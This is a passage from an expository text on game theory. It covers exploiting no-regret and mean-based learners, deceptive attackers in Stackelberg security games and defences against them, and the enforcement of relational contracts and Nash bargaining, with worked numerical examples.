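A no-swap-regret algorithm also keeps this sum growing more slowly than *T*. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, cite a construction by Blum and Mansour that turns any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. With only two actions, the two guarantees coincide. The only rule that swap regret adds is exchanging the two actions, and the learner would have gained as much from that as from always playing the first plus always playing the second.

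### What the optimizer can always get

Deng and colleagues call the party that knows about the algorithm the optimizer. They compare his earnings with his Stackelberg value, the most he could earn in a single round if he committed to a choice, possibly a random one, and the learner then best responded to it. In the concert game, this value is 2 for the Bach lover, because the learner joins him when he commits to going to Bach.

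An optimizer can provably get as close as he likes to his Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner by playing the commitment strategy every round. If that strategy would leave the learner indifferent between several responses, the optimizer adjusts it slightly so that the response he wants is strictly best. Every other response then adds to the learner's regret. If each one adds 0.05, the regret bound for multiplicative weights with three actions allows other responses in up to 42 per cent of 10,000 rounds, but in only 4.2 per cent of a million.

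To do this, the optimizer has to know the learner's payoffs but not which no-regret algorithm it uses. The proof also assumes that the learner has no action that others always match or beat. Neither party discounts the future, so the optimizer can wait for the learner to adapt.

The optimizer is guaranteed at least his Stackelberg value only in games with two players. In *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, D'Andrea (2022) constructs a game in which two learners react to each other as well as to the optimizer. The learners settle into a three-round cycle in which the optimizer averages −1/3 per round, below his Stackelberg value of 0, which is calculated assuming the learners always choose the equilibrium that is worst for him.

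In three cases the optimizer cannot earn noticeably more than his Stackelberg value:

- The game is constant-sum, like matching pennies. Whatever the learner secures through its regret guarantee comes straight out of his earnings.
- The learner has no swap regret. Take all the rounds in which it played a particular action, and look at the mixture of moves the optimizer made in those rounds. The action must be almost a best response to that mixture, so by definition he earned no more than his Stackelberg value there. The same is true for each of the learner's actions.
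- The learner has only two actions, since it then has no swap regret either.

### Switching halfway

With three actions, a mean-based learner may do worse. In the game that Deng and colleagues use, the optimizer picks a row and the learner a column. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff first. (The 0.1 stands for a number that shrinks toward zero in the original.)

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
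| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer gains only when he plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, which gives him 2. But if he commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. If he plays each row half the time, he averages 0 when the learner plays Right. His Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

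Suppose they now play 1,000 rounds, and the learner starts with Left and then always plays the column with the highest total so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then switches to Bottom.

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Optimizer's earnings | Totals at the end for Left, Middle, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
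| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

After the switch, the learner needs 50 rounds to drop Left. Middle is now its best column, but the first 500 rounds left Middle so far behind that it only catches up in round 1,000. The optimizer averages 0.9 a round, and in the original game this approaches 1. He still plays each row half the time, but he gains by playing Top first, when it loses him nothing, and Bottom second. He has to know when the game ends, because if he kept playing Bottom past round 1,000, the learner would soon move to Middle and he would lose 2 a round.

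The learner earned 50 in the first 500 rounds, lost 50 in the next 50 and earned nothing afterwards. Its regret is zero, since no single column would have earned more than zero overall. Its swap regret is 450, because Middle would have earned 1 in each of the 450 rounds in which the learner played Right. A no-swap-regret learner would have stopped playing Right long before the end.

### Free weeks and an expensive finish

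Deng and colleagues generalized an auction result from *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg, 2018). In that paper, the seller is the optimizer, the buyer follows a no-regret algorithm, and the buyer's value is redrawn at random each round. The seller can always earn at least as much per round as from the best single auction. If the buyer's algorithm is mean-based, the seller can design an auction that takes the buyer's entire surplus.

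Their auction is more elaborate, but a posted price is enough to show how the trick works. Suppose the buyer's value each week is 10 or 4 with equal probability. At each value, he buys as long as his past purchases at that value have not lost him money overall. The seller gives the good away for 900 weeks and then charges 100 a week for the last 100 weeks.

By week 900, buying has earned him 4,500 in the weeks when his value was 10 and 1,800 in the weeks when it was 4. At a price of 100, he loses 90 each time he buys with the high value, so his total from those purchases stays positive until the last of the 50 remaining high-value weeks, and he buys in all of them. With the low value, he loses 96 each time and stops after 19 purchases. The seller collects 6,900 out of a possible surplus of 7,000, whereas the best fixed price would earn her 5,000. The buyer ends up 24 worse off than if he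 had never bought, a negligible regret over 1,000 weeks.

The two-action result does not protect him, even though he has only two actions, because it assumes fixed payoffs and his value changes. If in the high-value weeks he had also stopped after 19 purchases at 100, he would have kept 2,790. He cannot see this because he keeps the two records separate. A regret measure that compares whole plans, with one action for each possible value, would reveal it.

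Braverman and colleagues found that a buyer can use other no-regret strategies that limit the seller to the revenue of the best single auction. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) define a measure called profile swap regret and prove that, in a general class of games, keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation. This settles a question that Mansour and others left open in 2022.

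### Protection is not the same as a good deal

A learner can be safe from manipulation and still earn very little, because the Stackelberg value may give the optimizer nearly everything. The buyer in the earlier example values each advertising slot at 10 and refuses every price above 1. If 1 is the lowest possible price, the 9 he gains each time is his Stackelberg value, so a no-swap-regret seller does no better against him than any other no-regret seller.

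A learner can also gain from being manipulable. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites contract settings in which both sides are better off when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm. A small change to the three-column game has the same effect. Suppose the learner receives an extra 1 whenever the optimizer plays Bottom, whichever column the learner plays, and the optimizer gets 0.1 from Top and Left. The extra payment does not affect the learner's comparisons between columns. Against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimizer now does best by playing Top throughout, which gives each of them 0.1 a round. Against the learner that follows the totals, the optimizer still switches halfway and averages 0.95 a round over the whole game, while the learner averages 0.5.

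A learner that does not know what the optimizer wants can still compare algorithms by whether one dominates another. In the 2024 paper, one algorithm dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every possible optimizer and substantially more against some. The paper shows that other algorithms dominate multiplicative weights in some games, but that none ever dominates a no-swap-regret algorithm. But infinitely many other algorithms are also undominated, and the one that dominates multiplicative weights is often not a no-swap-regret algorithm.

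The proof treats an algorithm as a menu. Each item is a set of long-run frequencies that an optimizer can bring about, such as 50 per cent Top and Left, 5 per cent Bottom and Left, and 45 per cent Bottom and Right in the 1,000-round example. The optimizer picks the item he likes best. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, so the optimizer does equally well against any of them in the long run. Every no-regret algorithm's menu includes all of those items, and any extra items may help or hurt the learner.

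*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), uses menus to find the best algorithm for a learner who knows how likely each kind of optimizer is. A defender who is unsure about attackers' payoffs has a similar problem. A computer can quickly find the best no-regret algorithm. With it, the learner in effect offers each kind of optimizer an outcome and switches to no-swap-regret play if the optimizer departs from it. The learner could earn more without the no-regret requirement, but the best algorithm then seems much harder to find when both the game and the number of possible optimizers are large.

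### How hard it is to find the best exploitation

The optimizer also faces a computational problem. Deng and colleagues describe a mean-based learner by a running total for each action. These totals define a point, and the point's position determines what the learner plays next. The optimizer's choices move the point, and finding the most profitable path for it is a control problem that Deng and colleagues left unsolved.

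*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) shows that any algorithm that runs in a reasonable time will, in some games, fall short of the optimizer's best result against multiplicative weights by at least a fixed amount per round. This holds unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof encodes a version of the travelling salesman problem as a game, so that exploiting the learner well would require finding a short tour.

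*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this to a wide range of mean-based learners and to optimizers who may randomise. Its games are built on a network of points. To profit from a point, the optimizer must first spend rounds "activating" it, which raises the learner's total for a particular action. He then "harvests" the point until that total falls back. If he activates two connected points, another of the learner's actions becomes more attractive and spoils the harvest. He therefore needs a large set of points with no connections between them, and finding one is a famously hard problem.

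Zero-sum games are easier for the optimizer. If he best responds to the learner's current probabilities in each round, his total will be within the learner's regret bound of the best possible.

These hardness results give a learner little protection in practice. They show that the best possible exploitation is hard to compute in games designed to be difficult, with many actions. The halfway switch and the free weeks required little computation, and the optimizer can always fall back on his Stackelberg value.

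### A learner with a secret that never changes

In the results so far, the optimizer either knows the learner's payoffs or faces a learner whose value is redrawn at random each round. Okumura (2026), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, studies a learner whose private value is fixed, like the weekly buyer's. He proves that a seller who knows the buyer's algorithm can, in the long run, take almost all the surplus from any no-regret algorithm, including those with no swap regret.

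Such an algorithm soon learns to respond well to any steady price, so it reveals the buyer's value just as the straightforward weekly buyer does. The seller can charge 7 for a tiny fraction of the relationship and learn whether the value is 10 or 4. She then charges 9.90 or 3.90 for the rest, and the algorithm learns to accept that price too.

This is consistent with Deng and colleagues' result. If the seller knows that the buyer values the good at 10, her Stackelberg value is already close to 10. No-swap-regret learning stops her from earning more than that, but this does not help the buyer, who needed to keep her from finding out his value.

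Okumura's remedy is to test whether the seller is adapting. The buyer's algorithm starts by trying every action equally often, whatever his value is. It then picks the action that did best and records the range of prices and deliveries that action produced. It keeps playing that action as long as the results stay statistically consistent with the early ones, and stops buying permanently if they drift. A seller who wants to keep selling therefore has to commit to her terms before learning anything about the buyer.

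A patient seller facing this algorithm cannot push the buyer's long-run gain below what he would get from the offer that would be best for her in a single sale. The size of this guarantee depends on her initial beliefs. If she thinks a value of 10 is 30 per cent likely, her best single-sale price is 4, and a high-value buyer is guaranteed at least 6 a week. If she thinks it is 50 per cent likely, her best price is 10 and the guarantee is zero.

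The algorithm also cannot distinguish a seller who changes the terms because costs have risen from one who does so to exploit the buyer. Either may trigger the permanent exit, and both sides then lose all future trades. Once that happens, the buyer would be better off resuming trade, so the scheme works only if he has bound himself to the algorithm.

### Regret when the counterpart reacts

All these measures of regret assume that the counterpart would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. Suppose Alice and Bob both play tit-for-tat in their prisoner's dilemma and cooperate for 1,000 rounds, earning 1 each per round where a lone defector would get 1.5. Alice's ordinary regret is 500, because she earned 1,000 and would have earned 1,500 by defecting every round if Bob had kept cooperating. But Bob would have defected from the second round on, and she would have earned only 1.5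 in total.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, point out that when both parties minimise ordinary regret in a repeated game where each can cooperate or defect, they end up defecting. In their example, each then gets 0.2 a round, whereas each would get 0.6 if both played tit-for-tat. Liu and colleagues propose a measure called repeated policy regret, which compares the learner's result with what another strategy would have earned, given how the counterpart would have reacted to it. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players have almost no regret.

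A learner can keep this regret low only if the strategy it compares itself with does not change too fast from round to round and the counterpart's memory is imperfect. A counterpart with perfect memory could decide from the learner's first move whether to cooperate forever. A learner that got that move wrong could never make up for it, and would have had no way to know beforehand which move was right.

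A counterpart who can use only the last few rounds can still respond to the distant past, because he can record it in his own recent moves. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of older events fades exponentially. If the fading rate is one half and the last nine rounds are fixed, earlier events can change the probability of any move by only about 0.1 per cent of its size.

One of their algorithms minimises repeated policy regret directly, without an idealised solver, but it also requires the counterpart to change his strategy slowly. The total size of his changes, divided by the number of rounds, must approach zero as the game gets longer. A counterpart who completely changes his strategy each time the number of rounds played doubles meets this condition, with about 20 changes in a million rounds, but one who does so every 100 rounds makes about 10,000 changes and does not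 meet it.

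## Attackers who mislead a learning defender

Security researchers study a learner who moves first and a counterpart who can lie to her. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender has too few guards to protect every target, so she commits to a random allocation. An attacker watches long enough to work out how often she guards each target, but not where the guards will be on a particular day, and then picks a target to attack.

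A defender's best allocation of guards depends on how much the attacker wants each target. If she doesn't know this, she can learn it by trying different allocations and observing his choices. Suppose he attacks a harbour that she guards 60 per cent of the time instead of a warehouse that she guards 40 per cent of the time. If getting caught is equally bad at both, the harbour must be worth more to him. After enough such choices, she can work out which allocation is best against him. Several learning algorithms use this method, which works only if he attacks the target he really prefers. An attacker who knows that she is learning may do better by choosing as if he had different preferences.

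### Two poachers and one patrol

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give an example in which a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher attacks one. Black-market prices determine whether the poacher is type A or type B. The two types are equally likely, and only the poacher knows his type.

| | Ranger | Poacher A | Poacher B |
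|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols 1, he attacks 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Patrols 1, he attacks 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Patrols 2, he attacks 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Patrols 2, he attacks 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the ranger does best to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. The attacker then expects zero from either area. Theorists usually assume that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender prefers, since she could make him strictly prefer it by changing the patrol slightly. So he attacks area 1, and she gets 1/2. Against type B, she does best to patrol each area half the time, and both get zero.

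If the poacher is truthful, she can learn his type from one test. When she patrols area 1 for 60 per cent of the time, type A attacks area 1 and type B attacks area 2. She can then choose the right patrol for each type and average 1/4.

But a type A poacher can attack area 2 in the test. The ranger then takes him for type B and patrols each area half the time, so he gains 1 a round from area 1 instead of zero. A type B poacher has no reason to mislead her, because being taken for type A would lose him 1/2 a round. Every poacher therefore behaves like type B, the ranger learns nothing, and her average falls to zero.

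The ranger can prevent this deception by changing how she treats type B. If she patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, a real type B poacher attacks area 2, and she gets −0.005 against him instead of zero. A type A poacher pretending to be type B must then attack area 2 as well, where he gains 1/3 half the time and loses 1 the other half. He does better by being honest, so the ranger averages 0.2475, nearly as much as if nobody could lie.

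This plan is a menu, in which the defender announces in advance how she will respond to each type of attacker she might detect. There is always a menu that makes honesty the attacker's best choice, and the best such menu earns the defender at least as much as any single patrol that ignores what she learns. In the poaching example, the best single patrol earns her zero.

Ignoring deception can reduce a leader's payoff far more than it does here. In another example, a leader expects a payoff of about 0.5 when followers are truthful, but half of the followers gain by imitating the other half, which reduces her payoff to 0.01. She could still secure 0.5 by making the same commitment whatever she hears from them.

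A lie can also help both sides. Suppose the leader in a prisoner's dilemma has to commit to one action for certain. She expects the follower to defect, so she defects too and both get −2. If he convinces her that he enjoys mutual cooperation, she commits to cooperating, and both get −1. This works only if he keeps cooperating, even though defecting would gain him more in any single round.

Finding the best menu is hard in general, but manageable when there are only a few possible types. Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than a hundredth of the best possible payoff when there are about a hundred types. A menu that makes every follower honest is not always the best one. In the games they use for the proof, the leader gains only from followers who lie. The revelation principle does not rule this out, because a follower who claims to be another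 type must also act like that type, and the leader may prefer those actions to the ones he would otherwise choose.

### Pretending to be the defender's exact opposite

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) examines which lie is best for the attacker in the kind of game used to schedule patrols at Los Angeles airport. In its example, one guard protects two targets. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds and nothing if it fails. The attacker gains 3 if he succeeds at target A, 1 if he succeeds at target B, and nothing if he is caught.

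If she knows this, she guards A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. He attacks A and gains 0.75 on average, and she loses 0.25. If he acts as though A were worth only 1 to him, she guards the two equally. He still attacks A, but now he gains 1.5 and she loses 0.5.

With these false payoffs, he seems to gain exactly what she loses. The defender's best allocation against such an opponent is her maximin strategy, which makes her worst possible outcome as good as it can be. Gan and colleagues prove that in every security game of this kind, an attacker who can imitate any type does best by getting the defender to play her maximin strategy. Learning therefore gains her nothing, because she could have calculated that strategy without knowing anything about him.

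This is because, in the example, the defender can always limit her expected loss to 0.5 by guarding both targets equally. Whatever she believes about the attacker, she will never choose an allocation with a higher expected loss. So the target she expects him to attack is always guarded at least half the time, and he can never gain more than 1.5, which is exactly what the maximin strategy gives him.

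The defender can defeat this lie too with a small adjustment. When the attacker seems to value both targets equally, she guards A 50 per cent of the time and B only 49 per cent. Someone who really valued them equally would attack B, so the liar has to attack B as well. He gains 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by being honest. But she should make this adjustment only when the attacker seems to value both targets equally. If she guarded B slightly less regardless of what she had learned, an honest attacker would also switch to B, and she would lose 0.76, more than she loses by being deceived.

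Gan and colleagues compare such policies by shifting all payoffs so that none is negative, then dividing what the defender gets by what she would have got from a truthful attacker. A policy's score is its lowest ratio across all possible attackers. With 1 added to the defender's payoffs in the example, a defender who ignores deception scores 0.5/0.75, or 67 per cent. The selective adjustment scores 98 per cent if the only possible attackers are one with the payoffs above and one who truly values both targets equally.

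If the number of attacker types is finite, a fast algorithm finds the defender's best policy here, unlike in general Stackelberg games. To test whether a given score is possible, the algorithm goes through the types from most to least favourable for the defender and assigns each the lightest protection that achieves the score without giving any earlier type a reason to imitate that type. This took about eight minutes with 5,000 types and 500 targets.

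A simpler policy works even if the defender has no list of possible types. She keeps the usual allocation, but when the attacker seems indifferent between several targets, she leaves him unsure which one he will have to attack. In the example, the liar would have to attack A or B with equal probability and would average 1, compared with 0.75 for honesty. He still gains by lying, but only a third as much.

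In simulations by Gan and colleagues, a defender was most vulnerable when the attacker could plausibly pretend to have interests exactly opposed to hers. When they generated the attacker types at random, a defender who ignored deception did almost as well as one with the best policy. When they added one type with exactly opposed interests, ignoring deception lost her much more. The best policy then sometimes recovered nearly everything she would have got from a truthful attacker, and the simpler policy usually did better than ignoring deception but worse than the best policy.

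In general Stackelberg games, the best lie is not always so simple. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the follower can still compute false payoffs that are optimal or nearly so, even when he is not limited to a finite list of types. His problem can therefore be easier to solve than the leader's.

### Making a lie cost more than it gains

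The maximin result ignores what the attacker loses while misleading the defender, because it assumes that she learns quickly and then uses what she learned for a long time. In the poaching example, a type A poacher who lies in the ranger's test gives up 0.8, because he loses 0.2 in area 2 when he could have gained 0.6 in area 1. If the ranger has no counter-policy, he then gains 1 in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.9, one later round makes the lie worthwhile. If they keep meeting indefinitely, the lie is worthwhile at any discount factor above 4/9.

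In *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019) compute optimal strategies for both sides over a fixed number of rounds, when only the attacker knows his type and he may attack deceptively. A defender who allows for deception can considerably reduce her losses. Like the buyer in his last week, an attacker in the final round has nothing left to influence, so he attacks the target he prefers.

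The attacker may also drop his false identity earlier. Both policies above assume that an attacker who imitates another type keeps acting like it. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that he could gain by switching back to his own best response, but they leave this out because it would reveal the deception and complicate the game. The omission matters because a menu that makes honesty best for an attacker who has to keep up the imitation can fail if he is willing to reveal himself. In the poaching example, suppose the ranger uses her improved menu and a type A poacher lies in the test, loses 0.2, and then attacks area 1 in the next round. She patrols it only about half the time, so he gains 1. Even if she then identifies him and he gets nothing more, he has made 0.8 in total, compared with 0.6 for honesty.

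In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-Myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) propose a different defence, reacting slowly. If the defender waits before using what she observes, the attacker loses from a lie immediately but gains from it only later. Suppose one lie in the poaching test could secure the poacher an extra 1 in every round from the moment the ranger reacts. At a discount factor of 0.9, a delay of 24 rounds reduces the present value of that gain to just under 0.8, so the lie is no longer worthwhile. At 0.99, the ranger would have to wait 481 rounds for the same effect.

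Delay cannot prevent every lie, because an attacker who is almost indifferent between two targets loses almost nothing by picking the wrong one. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore combine the delay with learning algorithms that tolerate small errors in his choices. They also reduce the number of observations the defender needs, which now grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets rather than to its cube.

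This relies on the same principle as making a buyer wait after each refusal, and it likewise works only if the attacker is less patient than the defender.

### Attack sequences that exploit a predictable defender

An attacker can exploit a learning defender without hiding his payoffs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, assume that the defender knows what attackers want but not how many targets they will attack in the next round. She could choose the allocation that would have been best against the attacks so far, but anyone who knows this rule can predict her next move, as with any learning rule that involves no randomness.

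In one example with two targets, the defender needs to consider only two allocations. One is to always guard target 2, and the other is to guard it two-thirds of the time and target 1 the rest of the time.

| Her payoff | One target attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard target 2 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| Split the guard | 7/12 | 1/2 |

The two allocations do equally well if there are ten double attacks for every three single ones. The attacker keeps the record close to this ratio so that each new attack can make the defender switch allocations. In a cycle of 13 rounds, he makes single attacks in rounds 2, 6 and 10 and double attacks in the rest. He makes each single attack just after the record has led her to guard only target 2. The single attack leads her to split the guard, and he then makes double attacks until she switches back.

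After the first round, she always has the wrong allocation. She earns at most 4.5 per 13-round cycle, but would have earned 6.75 by keeping either allocation throughout. Her regret therefore grows by at least 2.25 per cycle, or by about 173,000 over a million rounds.

With the payoffs in this example, the attacker also gains. When the defender always guards target 2, he gets nothing from attacking it, so he loses nothing by leaving it alone in those three rounds. Doing so makes her move part of her protection to target 1, which leaves target 2 exposed a third of the time. He makes at least 8 per cycle, compared with 6.5 if he attacked both targets in every round.

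Chen and colleagues remove this weakness by adding random noise to the defender's record before she chooses. The attacker can still react to everything she has done, but he cannot predict exactly when she will switch. Her expected regret then grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. In this example, their bound on her regret is about 13,900 after a million rounds. They get the same rate when she sees only how many attacks each target suffered, provided the attack sequence is fixed before play begins. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a slower rate in every game.

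In their simulations, a simpler method that settles on splitting the guard does better than their own algorithm in this example. They attribute this to the attack sequence, which was designed to fool a defender who keeps changing her mind. Their results also assume that attackers respond truthfully to each allocation, so the noise does not protect against an attacker who lies about which target he wants.

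### When the attacker makes mistakes

A defender can also be wrong about an attacker who is not trying to mislead her. Her best allocation often leaves him indifferent between several targets, and she counts on him to choose the one that hurts her least. In the two-target example with one guard, she expects him to attack A, which would give her a loss of 0.25. If he tossed a coin between A and B instead, she would lose 0.5 on average, the same as if he had deceived her.

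*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated computer network, where the defender, rather than the attacker, deceives by placing decoys. It compares a plan that assumes the attacker always picks his best target with one that assumes he picks each target with a probability proportional to exp(λ*U*), where *U* is his expected gain from it. He chooses at random if λ is zero and almost always picks the best target if λ is very large.

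In a network of 16 machines, the plan for a perfect attacker left five machines exactly tied. Under this plan, the defender was predicted to score −76.92 but scored about −77.4 against attackers who sometimes erred. The plan that allowed for errors scored 0.03 to 0.49 points higher against those attackers, even when it assumed the wrong λ, but 0.12 to 0.24 points lower against attackers who concentrated on their single best target.

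These differences are small, but the loss can be larger when the tied targets are less alike. Under an older scoring of the same machines' weaknesses, nine targets were tied, and the plan that assumes a perfect attacker fell about 17 points short of the predicted result. Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46 to 175 per cent, but those come from a separate test in which they rebuilt the payoffs for each of 25 settings.

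Changing the allocation slightly to break a tie has almost no effect on an attacker who makes mistakes. The defender has to make the target she prefers him to attack noticeably better for him, by an amount of the order of 1/λ, which leaves her with less protection elsewhere. The menus that deter liars rely on equally slight changes, so in practice they too may need larger changes that give up more protection.

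### What carries over to bargaining

Negotiators have the same incentive as attackers to misrepresent their payoffs. A negotiator may hide his interest in a contract term so that the other side will not charge him for it, much as an attacker hides his interest in a target so that the defender will guard it less. Gan and colleagues point out that their model also describes an employer who offers a menu of contracts to workers of unknown type, and a tester whose candidates may hide their ability to get an exam that suits them better.

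The attacker's best lie is to claim that his interests are exactly opposed to the defender's. He loses nothing by telling it, since he can strike without her consent. The lie works less well in bargaining, where a deal needs the counterpart's agreement and a bargainer who exaggerates the conflict too much may lose the deal. In Nash's barter example, suppose Jack claimed to value every object exactly as Bill does. No swap would then appear to benefit both of them, and Jack would lose the 5 units of utility he gains from an honest exchange.

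Bargaining also differs in who loses from the deception. The ranger may even benefit on the day the poacher attacks the wrong area to mislead her, but when a buyer refuses a worthwhile deal to mislead a seller, they both lose the surplus from it. The seller therefore bears some of the loss even if she is never fooled.

Finally, these defences require the learner to commit to a policy. A ranger can publish a patrol policy and follow it for a season. Sticking to a policy is harder for a seller who is tempted to cut her price after every refusal.

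## Contracts and self-enforcing agreements when a party can change strategy

A seller who cannot bind herself to a policy may still keep her side of a deal if she would lose more by breaking it than she would gain. Suppose a shop and a wholesaler trade every week on agreed terms. The wholesaler can cheat by sending poor goods, and the shop can cheat by underpaying. Each gains 5 a week when both keep the deal and 2 when both cheat. If only one cheats, it gains 8 and the other gets nothing.

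In any single week, each firm does better by cheating, whatever the other does. The deal can last only if cheating now makes later weeks worse for the cheater, or if something outside the relationship, such as a court, enforces it.

### What the future can enforce

Suppose each firm keeps the deal until somebody cheats, and cheats every week from then on. A wholesaler that cheats gains an extra 3 this week and loses 3 in every later week. With a discount factor of *d*, the later losses are worth

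3*d*/(1 − *d*)

today, which is at least 3 whenever *d* is at least 0.5. Firms that are patient enough therefore keep the deal without any contract.

Under the folk theorem, which generalises this example, sufficiently patient parties can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than its minimum. A pair is feasible if some combination of the parties' actions produces it. A party's minimum is what it can secure when the counterpart does its worst, which here is 2 because a firm can always cheat. A pair that gives each party at least its minimum is called individually rational.

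For example, the wholesaler might let the shop underpay every fourth week. The shop then averages 5.75 and the wholesaler 3.75, and the arrangement is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least about 0.73. This arrangement requires more patience than the equal deal because the wholesaler is strongly tempted to cheat just before a week in which it will earn nothing. The firms could also agree on the reverse arrangement, and cheating every week is an equilibrium too. So the theorem explains how a deal can last, but not which deal the parties will make. Modelling the negotiation does not settle this either. Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, find that the features economists usually add to represent bargaining power do not change the set of equilibrium payoffs.

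The threat to cheat forever also has a weakness, because after one lapse both firms would gain by forgetting it and returning to 5 a week. A wholesaler that expects this will cheat. A punishment works better if the victim does not want to cancel it. For example, a wholesaler that has cheated could have to send good goods for a week while the shop underpays, after which both return to the deal. If the wholesaler cheats during that week as well, the punishment starts again. Cheating now gains the wholesaler 3 and loses it 5 a week later, so the punishment deters it at a discount factor of 0.6 or more. The shop earns 8 in the punishment week, so it has no reason to cancel it.

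### When the shop may change hands

These threats deter a firm from deliberately changing its strategy, but they cannot prevent a change of owner. Suppose that each week there is a probability *q* that the shop changes hands, and that a new owner ignores the deal and always cheats. Keeping the deal still earns the wholesaler 3 a week more than a breakdown would, but only for as long as the old owner stays. The condition for keeping it becomes

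*d*(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5.

With a discount factor of 0.6, *q* can be at most one in six for the agreement to hold. If *q* is one in five, the wholesaler does best to cheat immediately, even if the current owner has been reliable for years. The owner's incentive weakens in the same way if he stops caring about the shop once he has sold it.

This illustration assumes that the chance of a sale is the same every week, that both firms know it, that the wholesaler hears of a sale before it ships the next order, and that nobody can persuade the new owner to keep the deal. If the wholesaler learned of the sale only when it was underpaid, it would lose a week's earnings to the new owner, and the highest tolerable *q* would fall to about one in ten. If some new owners kept the deal, the highest tolerable *q* could be higher.

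### Contracts that a court enforces

An enforceable contract removes the temptation to cheat, and it survives the sale of a shop if it binds the shop and not just the owner. The parties can still agree to rewrite it. In the model in Strulovici's *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture* (2013), the proposer offers new terms whenever he learns something from the other side's choice. Being able to sign a contract does not determine its terms, since a folk theorem still applies and many divisions are possible. Abreu and Pearce show that a small chance of commitment types reduces these to one.

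That division comes from a 1953 paper by Nash, in which each party first chooses how it will act if they fail to agree. These choices fix the disagreement point, and the product rule then divides the surplus. Suppose a union and an employer could share 10 a week under a contract. Until they sign one, the union can work normally, which gives each side 3, or work to rule, which gives the union 2 and the employer nothing. If it works normally, the product rule gives them 5 each. If it works to rule, the union gets 6 and the employer 4, because the threat costs the employer 3 a week and the union 1.

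Instead of applying this rule, Abreu and Pearce's parties imitate stubborn types and wait for each other to concede, as in Abreu and Gul's model, and the threat affects who gives way. Suppose the union works to rule and demands 6, the employer demands 5, and the interest rate is 10 per cent a week. Waiting costs the employer 4 a week, since it gets nothing during the dispute and could get 4 by conceding. If the union conceded, the employer would gain 1 a week forever, which is worth 10, so the employer is willing to wait only if the union concedes at a rate of 0.4 a week. The union loses 3 a week by waiting, so the employer has to concede at a rate of 0.3.

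Because the union concedes faster, its reputation for stubbornness grows faster, and the employer has to make up the difference by sometimes conceding at the start. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stubborn, the probability that the employer concedes immediately is 82 per cent. If the chance is one in a million, the probability is 97 per cent. If the union had made the same demand while working normally, the rates would have been 0.1 and 0.2, and the union would have had to concede instead.

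The union can thus get almost 6 by demanding 6 and working to rule, and the employer can get almost 4 by demanding 4. These shares add up to the whole 10, so no other division is possible. The argument depends on contracts because they let a party that accepts an offer know exactly what it will get. Without contracts, once both parties had revealed that they were ordinary, they would again face the many equilibria of the folk theorem.

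The result does not require patient parties, and it holds even if some stubborn types follow complicated rules that change over time or react to the other side. A constant demand with a constant threat still secures nearly the same share against them. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, derive this division in a second way, by developing a suggestion Nash made but did not pursue.

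### Stubborn parties who turn out to be soft

The single division depends on stubborn parties announcing their rules truthfully. *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Wolitzky, 2011) drops that assumption. In its example, two parties in a prisoner's dilemma could share 2 a round under a contract, and each gets 0 while both defect. If the only stubborn type demands 1 and never accepts less, each ordinary party gets 1.

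Now suppose that only one in *K* of the stubborn types is really tough. The rest make the same demand and act the same way, but each of them may give in at any moment. Wolitzky chooses their rate of giving in so that a counterpart who could have 1 immediately is just willing to hold out for 2. She goes on holding out until she is certain that she faces a tough type, which takes

ln *K* / *r*

rounds at an interest rate of *r*. If *K* is 10 and the interest rate is 10 per cent, that is 23 rounds. An ordinary party that imitates a tough type gets its 1 only after this wait, when it is worth 0.1 in present terms.

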